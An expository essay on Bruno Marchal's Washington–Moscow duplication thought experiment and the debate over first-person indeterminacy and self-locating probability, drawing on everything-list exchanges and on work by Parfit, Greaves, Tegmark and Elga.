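# Bruno Marchal's Washington–Moscow duplication and first-person indeterminacy

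## What happens in the Washington–Moscow experiment?

The Washington–Moscow duplication is a thought experiment about how much of their own future a person can predict. A machine in Brussels scans a traveller in full detail, destroying her body in the process. It sends the scan to Washington and Moscow, where a machine in each city builds a person from it. Both people remember walking into the machine in Brussels. Before the scan, someone asks the traveller which city she expects to find herself in.

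Bruno Marchal maintains that the traveller cannot predict with certainty which city she will find herself in, even if she knows everything the machines will do. An outside observer, however, can correctly predict that one person will emerge in Washington and one in Moscow. Marchal calls the traveller's uncertainty first-person indeterminacy, and thinks that anyone who expects to survive as a digital copy has to accept it.

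### Marchal and the everything-list

Marchal gives his affiliation as IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and received his doctorate in computer science from Lille in 1998. He wrote an earlier, longer thesis for Brussels in the mid-1990s, but it was never defended. In *Conscience et Mecanisme*, Marchal (2004) remarked that nobody had attacked the earlier thesis, and described the Lille thesis as a concise version of its third part. In his memoir *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) recalls that the Lille thesis was among the winners of *Le Monde*'s university research prize for 1998.

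Much of the argument about the experiment has taken place on the everything-list, an email discussion group founded by Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer. Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited subscribers on 15 January 1998 to discuss "the idea that all possible universes exist". He suggested topics including what prior probability to give to the universe one happens to be in, and how to predict the future from inside it. He had already sent a "copying related probability question" to an older list, Extropians, in September 1997, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

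Marchal was writing to the everything-list by 14 January 1999, a day before its first anniversary. *RE: Amoeba croaks* (Marchal, 1999), his message that day, answered a member who already had the thesis and was struggling with its French, so Marchal may have joined somewhat earlier. The next day, in *amoeba, decision and consciousness* (Marchal, 1999), he took up a question of Dai's about copied computations. Dai assumed that two computers independently running the same AI program on the same inputs count for twice as much conscious experience as one, and asked how much to count if the second computer only copies the first one's state after every operation. The list is still active, and its Google Groups page, *Everything List*, showed 5,812 conversations in January 2026.

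### The hypothesis

Later discussion mostly follows the numbering of a conference paper. There Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, starts from a hypothesis that he calls comp, short for computationalism, and defines it as the conjunction of three claims:

1. **Yes doctor.** There is some level of description of my parts at which a doctor could replace them with a functionally correct digital substitute, and I would notice no change in my experience. Someone who believes this would say yes to an artificial brain.
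2. **The Church thesis.** All universal digital machines can compute the same functions. Leaving speed aside, any one of them can imitate any other exactly.
3. **Arithmetical realism.** Statements such as "1+1=2", or that a certain program will eventually stop, are true or false independently of human beings and of the physical universe.

In a message to the list four years earlier, Marchal (2000), in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, had put the same hypothesis into one line:

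COMP = ∃n SURV-SUBST(n) + CT + AR

Here n is a level of description, SURV-SUBST(n) means that I survive a digital substitution at that level, and the plus signs mean "and". CT and AR are the second and third claims.

The duplication depends almost entirely on the first claim. The Church thesis supports the idea that the record made in Brussels describes a state of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and anyone can copy such a description. Arithmetical realism matters only much later, when Marchal tries to do without a physical computer. A reader who doubts that numbers are independent of us therefore still has to address the Washington–Moscow experiment.

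The n in the formula is the substitution level, which is the level of detail at which a copy must be correct for the person to notice no change. It might be the wiring of the neurons, individual molecules, or something finer. Comp requires only that such a level exists, and a scan at that level or a finer one is good enough. Marchal thinks that nobody can know their own substitution level, and he cites a consensus that Gödel's incompleteness theorem can show that a consistent machine cannot know which machine it is. The doctor in his story therefore has to bet on a level.

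The hypothesis also does not confine the person to the skull. Some philosophers hold that the surroundings play a direct part in consciousness, so Marchal speaks of a "generalised brain", meaning whatever portion of the universe one would have to emulate to emulate the person's consciousness. By 2004 he was allowing this to be the whole Milky Way. His 2000 version assumes an ordinary brain at the molecular level, but only to make the early steps easy to picture, and he drops the assumption later. Comp is therefore harder to reject than it first looks. If consciousness needs a body and a landscape, the copy becomes far harder to make, but this does not refute comp.

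The hypothesis excludes the view that a mind depends on the material it is made of. The computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye, who presented Marchal's work to French readers in Pour la Science (1998), separated the premise that we are digital machines from functionalism, the premise that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they consist of. Marchal's "yes doctor" assumes both. Someone who thinks that thought needs the particular chemistry of living neurons will refuse the operation, and the argument does not apply to their view.

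Marchal does not try to change that person's mind. In the 2004 paper, he describes comp as a working hypothesis and argues neither for it nor against it, because he wants to see what follows. If a contradiction follows, comp is false, though he warns readers not to mistake weirdness for contradiction. The draft English introduction to the thesis that Higgo (1999) passed on to the list in *RE: Marchal Thesis* states the same aim. When list members found his final conclusion absurd, Marchal replied that they were free to read the whole argument as a refutation of comp. He is stricter in his memoir, where he says that unpersuaded readers should either reject an assumption or point to an error in the reasoning.

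### One arrival: steps 1 and 2

In the first step, the traveller goes to a single destination. A machine in Brussels reads and destroys her and sends the record by radio or post to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds her from local organic material. Given comp, she survives. In the 2000 version, Marchal derives this result directly from survival with an artificial brain, since teleportation is the same operation with the replacement far from the original.

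Marchal also describes the journey in terms of belief, as he does again at step 3. He identifies the traveller with the set of things she believes. The trip adds one belief, that she has arrived in Helsinki, and the enlarged set contains no contradiction, so Marchal calls it a consistent extension of the old one.

At step 2 the record sits in storage for a year before the traveller is rebuilt from it. Marchal uses two diaries to state exactly what this changes. The traveller carries one into the machine, which destroys it and rebuilds it along with her, and its content is the first-person view. An observer who takes no part in the teleportation keeps the other, and its content is the third-person view. After the plain trip of step 1, both diaries record that someone went from Brussels to Helsinki. After the delayed trip, only the observer's diary includes a year in which there was no traveller.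 In a windowless booth, the traveller writes that she has arrived, exactly as she would have without the delay, because she could learn of the missing year only from an outside clue such as a newspaper.

The diaries let Marchal draw the distinction with very little theory. In *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, Marchal (2001) told the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that his own notion of the first person makes no magical use of consciousness. Even a sceptic about inner experience can read the diary and compare what the traveller predicted with what she wrote on arrival.

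### Two arrivals: step 3

The record of the scan can be used more than once. At step 3 the machine in Brussels sends it to Washington and Moscow, where machines rebuild the traveller independently and at the same time. Before the scan she has no reason to deny that she will survive in Washington, so finding herself there is one consistent extension of her present beliefs. By the same reasoning, finding herself in Moscow is another.

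Marchal then supposes that the traveller accepts comp, and asks her where she will be afterwards. She can give the third-person answer that anyone who wants to telephone her will be able to reach her in both cities. Marchal agrees, but he is asking where she will feel herself to be, meaning what her personal diary will contain. There will be two diaries by then, and neither will contain the sentence "I feel myself to be in both Washington and Moscow". The woman in Washington may believe, on general grounds, that somebody has also stepped out in Moscow, but she cannot be sure without a call or a video link. When she meets her double, she meets another person, whom Marchal compares to a twin fallen from the sky.

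| Step | What the traveller writes | What the observer writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Teleportation | I left Brussels and arrived in Helsinki. | She left Brussels and arrived in Helsinki. |
| 2. Teleportation with delay | I left Brussels and arrived in Helsinki. | She left Brussels and arrived in Helsinki a year later. |
| 3. Duplication | In one copy of the diary: I arrived in Washington. In the other: I arrived in Moscow. | She left Brussels and arrived in both cities. |

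Marchal infers from the last row that she cannot predict the city with certainty. John Clark, a long-standing member of the list, rejects this inference. For simplicity, Marchal also gives each city a probability of one half.

The duplication is the third of eight steps in Marchal's Universal Dovetailer Argument (UDA). Later steps introduce a computer that runs every possible program, a little of each in turn, and so produces infinitely many continuations of every person. Marchal argues that if the traveller's kind of uncertainty applies to all these continuations, then the laws of physics must come from a measure, a way of weighting the continuations as people experience them from within.

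### Earlier versions

The numbering and the cities took some years to settle. Delahaye described the indeterminacy in his Pour la Science column in January 1998, the month Dai opened the list. In his version, the traveller leaves Earth for the Moon and Mars. Delahaye calls the indeterminism the first result of Marchal's hypothesis and describes the research as about ten years old. That fits Marchal's publication list, which includes a Toulouse conference paper from 1988 and "Mechanism and Personal Identity" from 1991. The memoir traces only the teleportation argument further back. Marchal found it in his diary for 1980, a year in which he annoyed his friends at a café by repeatedly asking whether they would get into the machine.

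On the list, Marchal's first full statement of the indeterminacy seems to be a text he sent some weeks before reposting it on 31 January 2000. This version has 15 items. In item 4, the traveller goes from the centre of a galaxy to its edge while a star explodes at the opposite edge. The explosion makes no difference to her survival. In item 5, a machine at the opposite edge builds a second copy of her, and Marchal says that this makes no difference either. He concludes in item 6 that she is duplicable, and in item 7 that duplicability leads to first-person indeterminacy. Brussels, Washington and Moscow appear only in item 8, where the Moscow machine waits a year before building its traveller, as in step 4 of the later paper.

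Marchal needs the premise that a computation in one place does not depend on remote events. Placing a machine across the galaxy makes this premise easier to see than placing it in another city. In 2000 he lists it among his assumptions as "3-locality", but in 2004 he only remarks that the Moscow reconstruction is independent of the Washington one. The premise matters because some people would say that a person survives teleportation only if no rival copy exists. They have to dispute item 5, since on their view a machine at the far side of the galaxy can determine whether the traveller survives.

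In his January 2001 reply to Schmidhuber, Marchal already had the traveller reconstructed in both Washington and Moscow, with the two reconstructions on an equal footing, but he did not number the steps. The name "step 3" dates from the 2004 paper. Later messages on the list usually start the traveller in Helsinki, which in the 2004 paper is only her destination in step 1.

The idea of duplicating a person predates all of these texts. In 1775 the philosopher Thomas Reid asked Lord Kames whether two or three intelligent beings made from the material of his brain would all be him. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a teletransporter that destroys a person on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, and also considers what happens when the machine leaves the original alive. Marchal says that he came to teleportation independently, under the name "translator", and was discouraged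 to find much of what he had wanted to write in *The Mind's I*, the 1981 anthology by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett. He still recommends it as the best introduction to his thesis. Parfit asks whether the replica is the same person as the one who entered the machine, and whether that is what matters. Marchal's traveller has already said yes to the doctor, so she takes her survival for granted and wants to know what she will see when the door opens.

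## Does it follow that the traveller cannot predict the city?

Marchal argues by elimination that the traveller cannot predict the city. When he explained step 3 to newcomers in April 2019, he had her choose one of five predictions and write it in her diary before pressing the button. The women who arrive in Washington and Moscow both carry that prediction, and each can mark it right or wrong after she has opened the door and someone has handed her a cup of coffee.

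| Prediction | Woman in Washington | Woman in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| I will die. | Wrong | Wrong |
| I will feel that I am in Washington. | Right | Wrong |
| I will feel that I am in Moscow. | Wrong | Right |
| I will feel that I am in both at once, tasting both coffees. | Wrong | Wrong |
| I will feel that I am in one or the other. | Right | Right |

Marchal counts a prediction as good only if both women mark it right, which leaves "one or the other".

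The prediction of death fails because in each city someone remembers writing it, and the traveller has already accepted that such a person is a survivor. The prediction of being in both cities at once fails because nothing connects the two brains. The prediction "Washington" is true for the woman in Washington, but the woman in Moscow survived just as well and finds it false. In 2012 Marchal put this as a proof by contradiction. If an algorithm, or even a God, could name the city in advance, the copy in the other city would refute the prediction, and comp gives no reason to ignore her. Marchal therefore denies that he assumed the indeterminacy. He thinks it follows from copying one state into two places.

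The answer depends heavily on the rule that every copy must confirm the prediction. In the April message Marchal introduced this rule to keep the exercise easy, but in March he had made it part of the definition of a correct prediction about first-person experience. A critic could instead count a prediction as good if at least one copy confirms it. "Washington" and "Moscow" would then both be good predictions, and the traveller could make both with confidence.

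### Why the coffee is certain

In July 2015 Marchal supported the stricter rule by asking John Clark what the traveller should expect if a cup of coffee awaits her in both cities. Clark agreed, without enthusiasm, that she should expect coffee, since it makes no difference who "I" is if everybody gets some. Marchal replied that Clark then had to accept the rest of the argument. Getting coffee is certain because it happens in both cities. Arriving in exactly one city also happens in both, so "Washington or Moscow" is certain too. Neither copy will write that she is seeing two cities, so "Washington and Moscow" has probability zero.

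Marchal also expressed this in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, which describes a situation as a "world" from which certain other worlds are accessible. Here the starting world is the traveller before the scan, and the accessible worlds are her continuations. A proposition p has probability one for her if it holds in every continuation and she has at least one:

P(p) = 1 when □p ∧ ◇⊤

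The box □ means "in every continuation", the diamond ◇ means "in some continuation", and ⊤ is any trivial truth, so ◇⊤ only requires that a continuation exists. Without that condition, a traveller facing certain death would be certain of everything. She would have no continuations, and so none in which "coffee" or "no coffee" was false. Both would therefore count as true in every continuation.

In this notation, □(W ∨ M) is true before the scan, while □W and □M are both false. But ◇W and ◇M are both true, because one continuation is in Washington and one is in Moscow. For a person with a single continuation, □ and ◇ always agree, so ordinary speakers have never had to decide which of them "I will" expresses, but the traveller has to. She can truthfully write "I will be in Washington" if it means ◇W, but not if it means □W. On the ◇ reading, she can also write the same about Moscow. Clark's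 agreement about the coffee does not show which reading is correct, since coffee is certain on both.

### Clark's objection

Clark does not choose between these readings, because he thinks Marchal has failed to ask a question. "You" and "the first-person experience" are singular, but after the duplication there are two people and two experiences. Everyone at the starting point in Helsinki can correctly predict that the Moscow man will see only Moscow, the Washington man will see only Washington, and both will have a first-person experience. Clark asks Marchal what exactly they failed to predict.

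Anyone can find out how a tossed coin landed by looking at it, but after the duplication, even someone who has read both diaries still cannot say which city "he" turned out to see. Clark concludes that there was never anything to be uncertain about.

Defining the traveller more carefully does not fix the question either, in his view. If "the Helsinki man" means anyone who remembers being in Helsinki yesterday, then two people fit the definition and they see different cities, so the Helsinki man sees two cities. If it means the man exactly as he was yesterday, he sees neither city, because yesterday no longer exists, but by that definition all of us die constantly, even without a duplicating machine.

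Marchal accepts the definition by memory and replies that Clark has confused the first-person and third-person views. He grants that, in the third-person view, the Helsinki man will end up in both cities, as both the Washington man and the Moscow man. But nobody will ever see two cities at once. Each man will report one city and say that he could not have named it in advance. Marchal challenges Clark to give an algorithm that predicts the city if there is no indeterminacy. Clark answers that he cannot write an algorithm until someone tells him what it should compute. He argues that asking for the first-person view does not specify this, because every experience is a first-person experience and there will be two of them.

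Clark is right that no fact about either man remains unpredicted, but he goes too far in calling the question gibberish. The traveller can write "I will be in Washington", and both men can later check it, knowing what they are checking. The man in Washington will find it true and the man in Moscow will find it false, so there is no single answer to whether the prediction came true.

In *For John Clark*, another list member, Jason Resch (2013), tried to show that Clark was being inconsistent. Clark did not object to physicist Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs and the observer divides along with the results. Everett described his theory as deterministic as a whole but probabilistic for the observers inside it. Resch asked why Clark would allow uncertainty there and not in Marchal's experiment. Clark replied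 that in both cases, and in classical physics too, John Clark does not know what John Clark will see next, and asked, "So what?" Marchal took this as agreement and invited him to go on to step 4.

Clark meant something weaker, that even a deterministic Newtonian system can be unpredictable if calculating what it will do takes longer than watching it. Resch had already explained that Marchal's case is different because the uncertainty is supposed to remain even when the traveller knows the entire system and how it will evolve. That makes Marchal's claim more interesting than Clark allowed, but also harder to defend, because someone who knows all of that seems to know everything there is to know.

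Later that month Resch tried to avoid the trouble over pronouns. He imagined a conscious AI watching a ball in a simulated field. The computer forks the whole simulation eight times, a second apart, and after each fork the ball turns red in one process and blue in the other. This produces 256 processes, and the AI in each remembers only one sequence of colours. Anyone else in the field would be copied too, and would agree about the colours with the AI in the same process.

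Brent Meeker, a regular participant, thought this was no different, since "the AI" has two referents after a fork just as "you" does. In his view, "a person" is only a model, useful when there is no duplication. Resch asked what model should replace it in a world of mind uploading and split brains. Marchal called personal identity a distraction from his argument, which needs only the belief that one would survive with an artificial brain. But that belief is about a person surviving, and at step 3 Marchal applies it to two copies at once, where Meeker thinks the model stops working.

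### Parfit's empty question

In philosophy, Parfit (1993) takes a position close to Meeker's. *The Indeterminacy of Identity* discusses a case he calls My Division, in which each half of his brain goes into a different body and both resulting people are psychologically continuous with him. Parfit says that whether he would be either of them is an empty question, because the possible answers are different descriptions of the same outcome. Someone could know exactly what would happen without answering it.

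If people insist on an answer, Parfit recommends "neither". Choosing one of the two would be arbitrary. Saying "both" would either distort the concept of a person or violate the transitivity of identity, since two people who were each identical to the original person would have to be identical to each other. Parfit calls "neither" the best description but denies that it is the truth. He also denies that division is therefore as bad as death, because the original person's relation to each of the two contains everything that matters in survival.

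The traveller will see Washington only insofar as she becomes the woman there, so Marchal's question about experience is hard to separate from Parfit's question about identity. Pomona College's *Parfit’s Teletransporter Notes for November 20* connects the two for a machine that produces two copies. It gives the answer "There's no saying" both to whose experiences I will have and to which copy I will be, and adds that one can only describe what will happen. A traveller who accepts this can leave the line in her diary blank without lacking any information. She could even write "neither woman will be me", so long as she did not take that as bad news. Marchal's table has no row for this, because his traveller has already said that she survives in each city.

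### Saunders against Loewer

Some philosophers of physics think that a person about to divide should be uncertain. In *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability*, Simon Saunders considers an observer in Everett's universe who is about to measure the spin of an electron. One of her successors will see "up" and another "down". Saunders was answering the philosopher Barry Loewer, who had argued that she should not have a degree of belief of one half in seeing "up", because either she will not exist afterwards, and her degree of belief should be zero, or she is both successors, and should be certain of seeing "up" and certain of seeing "down".

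Saunders replies by elimination, much as Marchal does. The observer could expect nothing, to be both successors, or to be just one of them. Expecting nothing is implausible, since she would expect to survive if she had only one successor. Expecting to be both is wrong because the two successors "do not share a single mind", and no one knows what it would be to anticipate seeing incompatible results at once. She should therefore expect to be one or the other. The successors' later reports play the role of Marchal's diaries. Both will say that an expectation of becoming one or the other was fully satisfied. If she had expected to be both at once, each would report that she was mistaken.

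Loewer's deeper objection is that it is rational to assign a probability to a future event only if one is ignorant of some matter of fact. Saunders tests this condition on a man who will divide symmetrically, where the law gives his property to whichever successor wakes first. Saunders says the man cannot know whether he will keep or lose his property, because there is no fact of the matter beforehand. Afterwards, each successor remembers having wondered and now has an answer, so each has learnt something. Saunders replies that requiring the fact to exist before the division would also rule out theories in which the future is really a matter of chance, including Loewer's own, in which minds evolve at random.

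### Expecting each city

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2003) accepts much of this picture but draws the opposite conclusion. She agrees with Saunders that there is no hidden fact about which successor is really the original. She then defines "a person will experience X" to mean that some later stage of that person experiences X. By this definition, the observer, whom Greaves calls Alice, will see "up" and will also see "down". Alice knows this, so she should expect each result with certainty. Greaves says "each" because no later stage of Alice sees both.

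Marchal's five predictions include one that the traveller will be in both cities at once, which both women refute, but not one that she will be in Washington and also, separately, in Moscow. We can't tell from the diaries whether this missing prediction is correct, because that depends on what "I" means. If "I" covers everyone who continues the traveller, the woman in Washington can confirm the prediction by telephoning Moscow. If "I" means only the woman now holding the diary, half of the prediction is false.

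Greaves also considers the rule that one can be certain only of experiences that all one's successors share, which is Marchal's rule in other words. She grants that in this sense Alice should expect to see one result and not both. But she denies that this makes Alice uncertain, because being uncertain means thinking there is a fact one does not know. If there is no fact about what Alice's one successor will see, asking what that successor will see falsely presupposes that Alice has only one. Greaves compares it to asking exactly where an electron is when quantum mechanics gives it no exact location.

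Greaves also answers Saunders's charge that requiring uncertainty to be ignorance of some fact would rule out real chance. She holds that facts exist timelessly, so if an experiment has one chancy outcome, there is already a fact about what it will be, even though nothing in the present determines it. A person can be ignorant of that fact, but there is no such fact when the person divides. Someone who believes that the future is not yet real will find this answer less convincing.

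A later paper, *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019), again defends uncertainty. In its example, Alice will divide into a successor who sees "up" on a branch of weight 0.7 and another who sees "down" on a branch of weight 0.3. The paper takes these weights to be objective probabilities, and Alice matches her expectations to them. She does not give probability one to observing both results, because she does not believe that she will be the pair of successors. Greaves does not believe that either, so the argument depends on the weights, which Marchal's machines do not provide.

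In Resch's thread on the everything-list, Chris Peck applied Greaves's paper to Marchal's argument. Peck argued that the traveller has accepted as an axiom that she survives in both cities. In his view, if she writes "one or the other", she is imagining a "real me" that follows only one path, a mistake that someone who truly believed comp would not make. Marchal asked what Peck would expect if a machine made enough copies of him to watch every possible black-and-white film, one film each. Peck answered that he would expect to see each film. He said he would refuse to take part, because a vast number of his successors would watch ninety minutes of static and others would get static in place of the ending.

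Resch objected that a traveller could not tell from the inside whether the machine had sent her to both cities or picked one at random. This explains why each copy's arrival seems random to her, but the traveller in Marchal's story knows beforehand which kind of machine it is. Peck said that someone who bets on being in both cities wins by turning up in either, just as someone who bets on "heads or tails" wins whatever the coin does. But a bet that wins in either city is the one Marchal recommends, so Peck's comparison is no stronger than Resch's objection.

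The diaries establish that no prediction of a single city will satisfy both copies, and no one in this dispute denies it. Marchal describes this as something the traveller cannot know. Greaves and Peck take it to show only that she should stop looking for a single city. The diaries cannot settle this disagreement, since each woman will write the same words whichever side is right.

### Doubt from the future

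Peck suspected that his opponents were assuming that a doubt which arises after the duplication also exists before it. Just after the duplication, before the door opens, each copy knows that she is in one of two cities but not which. Peck said there is no room for such doubt before the duplication. A member posting as LizR agreed, and thought that the feeling of uncertainty comes from our habit of assuming we are one continuous person. Marchal replied in Resch's thread that if he is sure today that he will be uncertain tomorrow about the result of an experiment, then he is in doubt about it today.

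Knowing that you will be uncertain later does not, in general, make you uncertain now. A person who lies down for a nap at noon may be sure that she will wake up unsure of the time, even though she knows the time now. Greaves identifies a further difficulty when a person is duplicated. The copy behind the closed door is ignorant of a real fact, namely which of the two copies she is. Before the scan, the traveller is not yet either copy, so there is no such fact for her to be ignorant of.

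Greaves does accept a similar principle about action. If the traveller can work out now how her successors should rationally bet behind their closed doors, and she will learn nothing relevant in the meantime, she should adopt the same betting strategy before she leaves. So even a traveller who is sure she will see each city may have to decide how much weight to give Washington and how much to give Moscow.

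## What probability should the traveller give to each city?

Marchal gives each city a probability of one half, mainly because of a symmetry. If the technicians secretly swapped the two destinations, the traveller would notice no difference. She should therefore give Washington and Moscow the same probability, and since the two probabilities add up to one, each is one half.

Marchal says that he uses the number only to simplify the presentation. In the later steps of his argument, he looks for the right measure of the traveller's uncertainty, which might turn out to be a degree of credibility instead of a probability. His argument requires only that this measure be unaffected by changes she cannot notice.

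He also thinks that bets and repeated trials support one half, provided that the machines copy whole groups of people. Suppose the traveller bets on Moscow, at even odds, with a bookmaker who stays in Brussels. Afterwards one woman telephones to claim her winnings and another to concede, and the bookmaker cannot tell whether the bet has won. If the bookmaker goes into the machine with her, each city has its own bookmaker. The one in Moscow pays, the one in Washington collects, and everyone within each city agrees about who won there. Marchal calls this shared point of view "first-person plural". Inside each group, the outcome looks like an ordinary chance event that anyone present can check, although an observer outside both groups sees nothing random.

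At even odds, she gains in Moscow exactly what she loses in Washington, so the bet is fair in that sense. But this makes one half the right probability only if a euro is worth the same to her in both cities. Suppose she refuses a bet that would win her thirty euros in Moscow and lose her ten in Washington. She may think Washington is more than three times as likely as Moscow, or she may care more than three times as much about the woman who will be in Washington as about the one in Moscow, and we can't tell which from her bets alone.

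### Ten rounds

To repeat the trial, both women return to Brussels after the first round and the machine duplicates each of them again. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 women, each with a diary that lists ten cities, and every possible list occurs exactly once. Moscow appears exactly five times in 252 of the diaries (24.6%), and four to six times in 672 of them (65.6%). Most of the diaries look like records of coin tosses.

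The 65.6% figure describes the whole collection of diaries and follows from arithmetic. Before the first round, the traveller wants to know what to expect of her own diary. She can give it a 65.6% chance of being in that group only if she gives each of the 1,024 diaries equal weight. But a weight of 1/1,024 is ten halves multiplied together, so she has already assumed the probability of one half that the repeated trials were supposed to support.

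The same diaries would exist even if the weights were unequal. The last column of this table gives Moscow nine times Washington's weight in every round.

| Times in Moscow | Diaries | Share of weight, cities equal | Share of weight, Moscow nine times Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 176 | 17.2% | under 0.001% |
| 4 to 6 | 672 | 65.6% | 1.3% |
| 7 or 8 | 165 | 16.1% | 25.1% |
| 9 or 10 | 11 | 1.1% | 73.6% |

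With these weights, the traveller should expect to have one of only 11 diaries. The description of the machines does not determine which column is right.

### Cloned people and quantum branches

In *Many Worlds in Context* (2008), the physicist Max Tegmark uses a similar experiment to defend Everett's many-worlds theory. An anaesthetist sedates you, makes a perfect clone of you, and wakes you both in identical rooms numbered 0 and 1 on the outside. Tegmark says you should bet on your room at 50-50 odds, because someone who feels that they are you will wake up in each. After ten rounds there are 1,024 rooms with ten-digit binary numbers, and he gives each room the same probability. You can then be 89% confident that between 30% and 70% of your digits will be ones, just as if you were the only patient and the hospital had put you in a random room.

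One clone will find the number 0000000000 on the door. If she uses it to test whether the hospital carried out the experiment it described, she will wrongly conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that it did not. Tegmark thinks this is no worse than ordinary statistics, in which anyone who claims 99.9% confidence accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of being misled by fluke data.

In Everett's theory the observer also has several successors, and Tegmark argues that randomness appears in exactly the same way when the branches have equal amplitudes. An amplitude is a number that quantum mechanics attaches to each branch. The Born rule says that the probability of a result is the square of the amplitude's size. This square is the branch's weight, and it can differ between branches. If a measurement has one result of weight 0.9 and another of weight 0.1, ten repetitions produce the same 1,024 possible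 records as before, but counting those records would give the wrong probabilities. The results physicists get from such measurements fit the last column of the table.

Tegmark accepts that the rule for unequal weights is special to quantum mechanics and comes from the theory's mathematical structure. His cloning example shows how a deterministic process can produce outcomes that look random to each person inside it, but it doesn't explain where the weights come from.

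### One Washington and nine Moscows

In his January 2000 message, Marchal considered a case where the two cities are not symmetric. The traveller wakes in ten simulated environments, one of Washington and nine of Moscow. The nine Moscow simulations are deterministic and identical, so the nine women there have the same experiences.

Suppose one copy wakes in Washington and nine wake in identical simulations of Moscow. Washington gets a probability of 1/10 if the traveller counts copies, but 1/2 if she counts distinguishable experiences, since there are only two. Marchal's argument relies on the idea that differences she cannot notice do not affect what she should expect. No copy in Moscow can notice how many identical simulations are running, so by that reasoning the nine should count as one, and Washington's probability should be 1/2.

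Marchal then showed that this way of counting gives a false prediction once a universal dovetailer is running every program. Suppose a brain has n inputs, each either on or off. The dovetailer produces all 2ⁿ possible input patterns for the next step. If each distinguishable pattern counts once, they are all equally likely, and since nearly all are noise, everyone should expect to see static at every moment. People do not see static, so Marchal concluded that either comp is false or this way of counting is wrong.

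He suggested giving weight to whole histories of computation instead of single states. But separate histories can merge when a person forgets things, and he had never managed to define how much weight each history should get. He called this a weakness he had never tried to hide. In his view, it was not fatal to the Universal Dovetailer Argument, but it nearly ended the hope of finding the probabilities by intuition, and he turned to modal logic instead. His message gives no final number for the ten simulations.

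Counting experiences causes difficulties even without the dovetailer. Suppose that after an hour a different number appears on the wall in each simulated Moscow. There are now ten distinguishable experiences, so by this method the traveller should give Washington a probability of 1/2 for the first hour and 1/10 for the second, although nobody has moved between the cities. Counting copies avoids this result, but it requires a rule for when two computations are separate copies. Dai's question about a second computer that only copies the first one's state raised the same difficulty.

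### Behind the closed door

The problem changes once the traveller's successors are awake behind their closed doors and neither knows which city she is in. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, and it can remain even if a successor knows everything else about the world.

Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), defends a rule for such cases. Dr Evil, safe in a base on the moon, plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate is reading the same message and having the same experiences. The force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil, and should therefore surrender.

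Elga's indifference principle assigns equal credence to two predicaments that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike to the people in them. He restricts it to a single world because otherwise you would have to think you were as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be reading normally. Under the principle, each woman behind a closed door should have a credence of one half that she is in Washington. In Marchal's case of the ten simulations, that credence should be 1/10, provided that nine identical simulations contain nine people.

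This dependence on numbers makes Elga uncomfortable. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own, that would be tortured if they surrendered. The defence force could respond with thousands of its own, and he could respond with millions. Elga keeps the principle even though the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

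He does not simply assume it, either. In his Toss&Duplication case, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads while a man called Al is asleep, and duplicate him whatever the result. On waking, he could be Al or the duplicate, and the coin could have landed heads or tails. Elga makes three claims about his credences:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learns that he is Al, it should stay at 10%.
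3. If he learns only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, it should also stay at 10%.

The second and third claims imply that "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" are equally likely. Tails has a credence of 90%, so each gets 45%. By the second claim, "Al and heads" must then get 5%, which leaves 5% for "duplicate and heads". The credence in being Al is therefore 45% plus 5%, or one half.

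The argument depends mostly on the third claim. To defend it, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. Whoever wakes has exactly the information the third claim describes. Elga says this person has learnt nothing relevant to the toss, so his credence in heads should not change.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this reasoning is circular. Let a be the man's credence that he is Al before he takes account of the coma rule. Bayes' theorem then gives his new credence in heads:

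P(heads) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

This equals 10% only if a is one half. If he starts 90% confident that he is Al, he can consistently raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50% on waking, and in fact he should. Elga's claim that waking teaches the man nothing about the coin therefore assumes the equal credences Elga wants to prove. Azhar and colleagues still consider indifference a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility. They also report a different objection from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who doubts that the man can give his identity a precise probability and suggests that a range might be more appropriate.

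Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, start instead from the principle that changes elsewhere in the world should not affect the probabilities an observer gives to the state of a local system. Their simplest example has two quantum branches of equal amplitude and two detectors that each display a playing-card suit. The experimenter has not looked yet and does not know which branch she is on.

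| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | heart, club | diamond, spade |
| New wiring | heart, spade | diamond, club |

Rewiring the second detector should not change the probability that the first one shows a heart. The heart is on the first branch in both rows, so that branch is equally likely under either wiring. Likewise, what the first detector shows should not affect the probability of a spade. But the spade is on the second branch in the original wiring and on the first in the new one. The original second branch must therefore be as likely as the new first branch, which is as likely as the original first branch.

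The argument works only for equal amplitudes, since otherwise the spade would move between branches of different weights. Sebens and Carroll extend it to derive the Born rule, and they use a stronger version of their principle to derive equal credence for ordinary copies of a person. They openly state the premise they rely on, and anyone who favours one copy over another has to explain why distant changes should matter.

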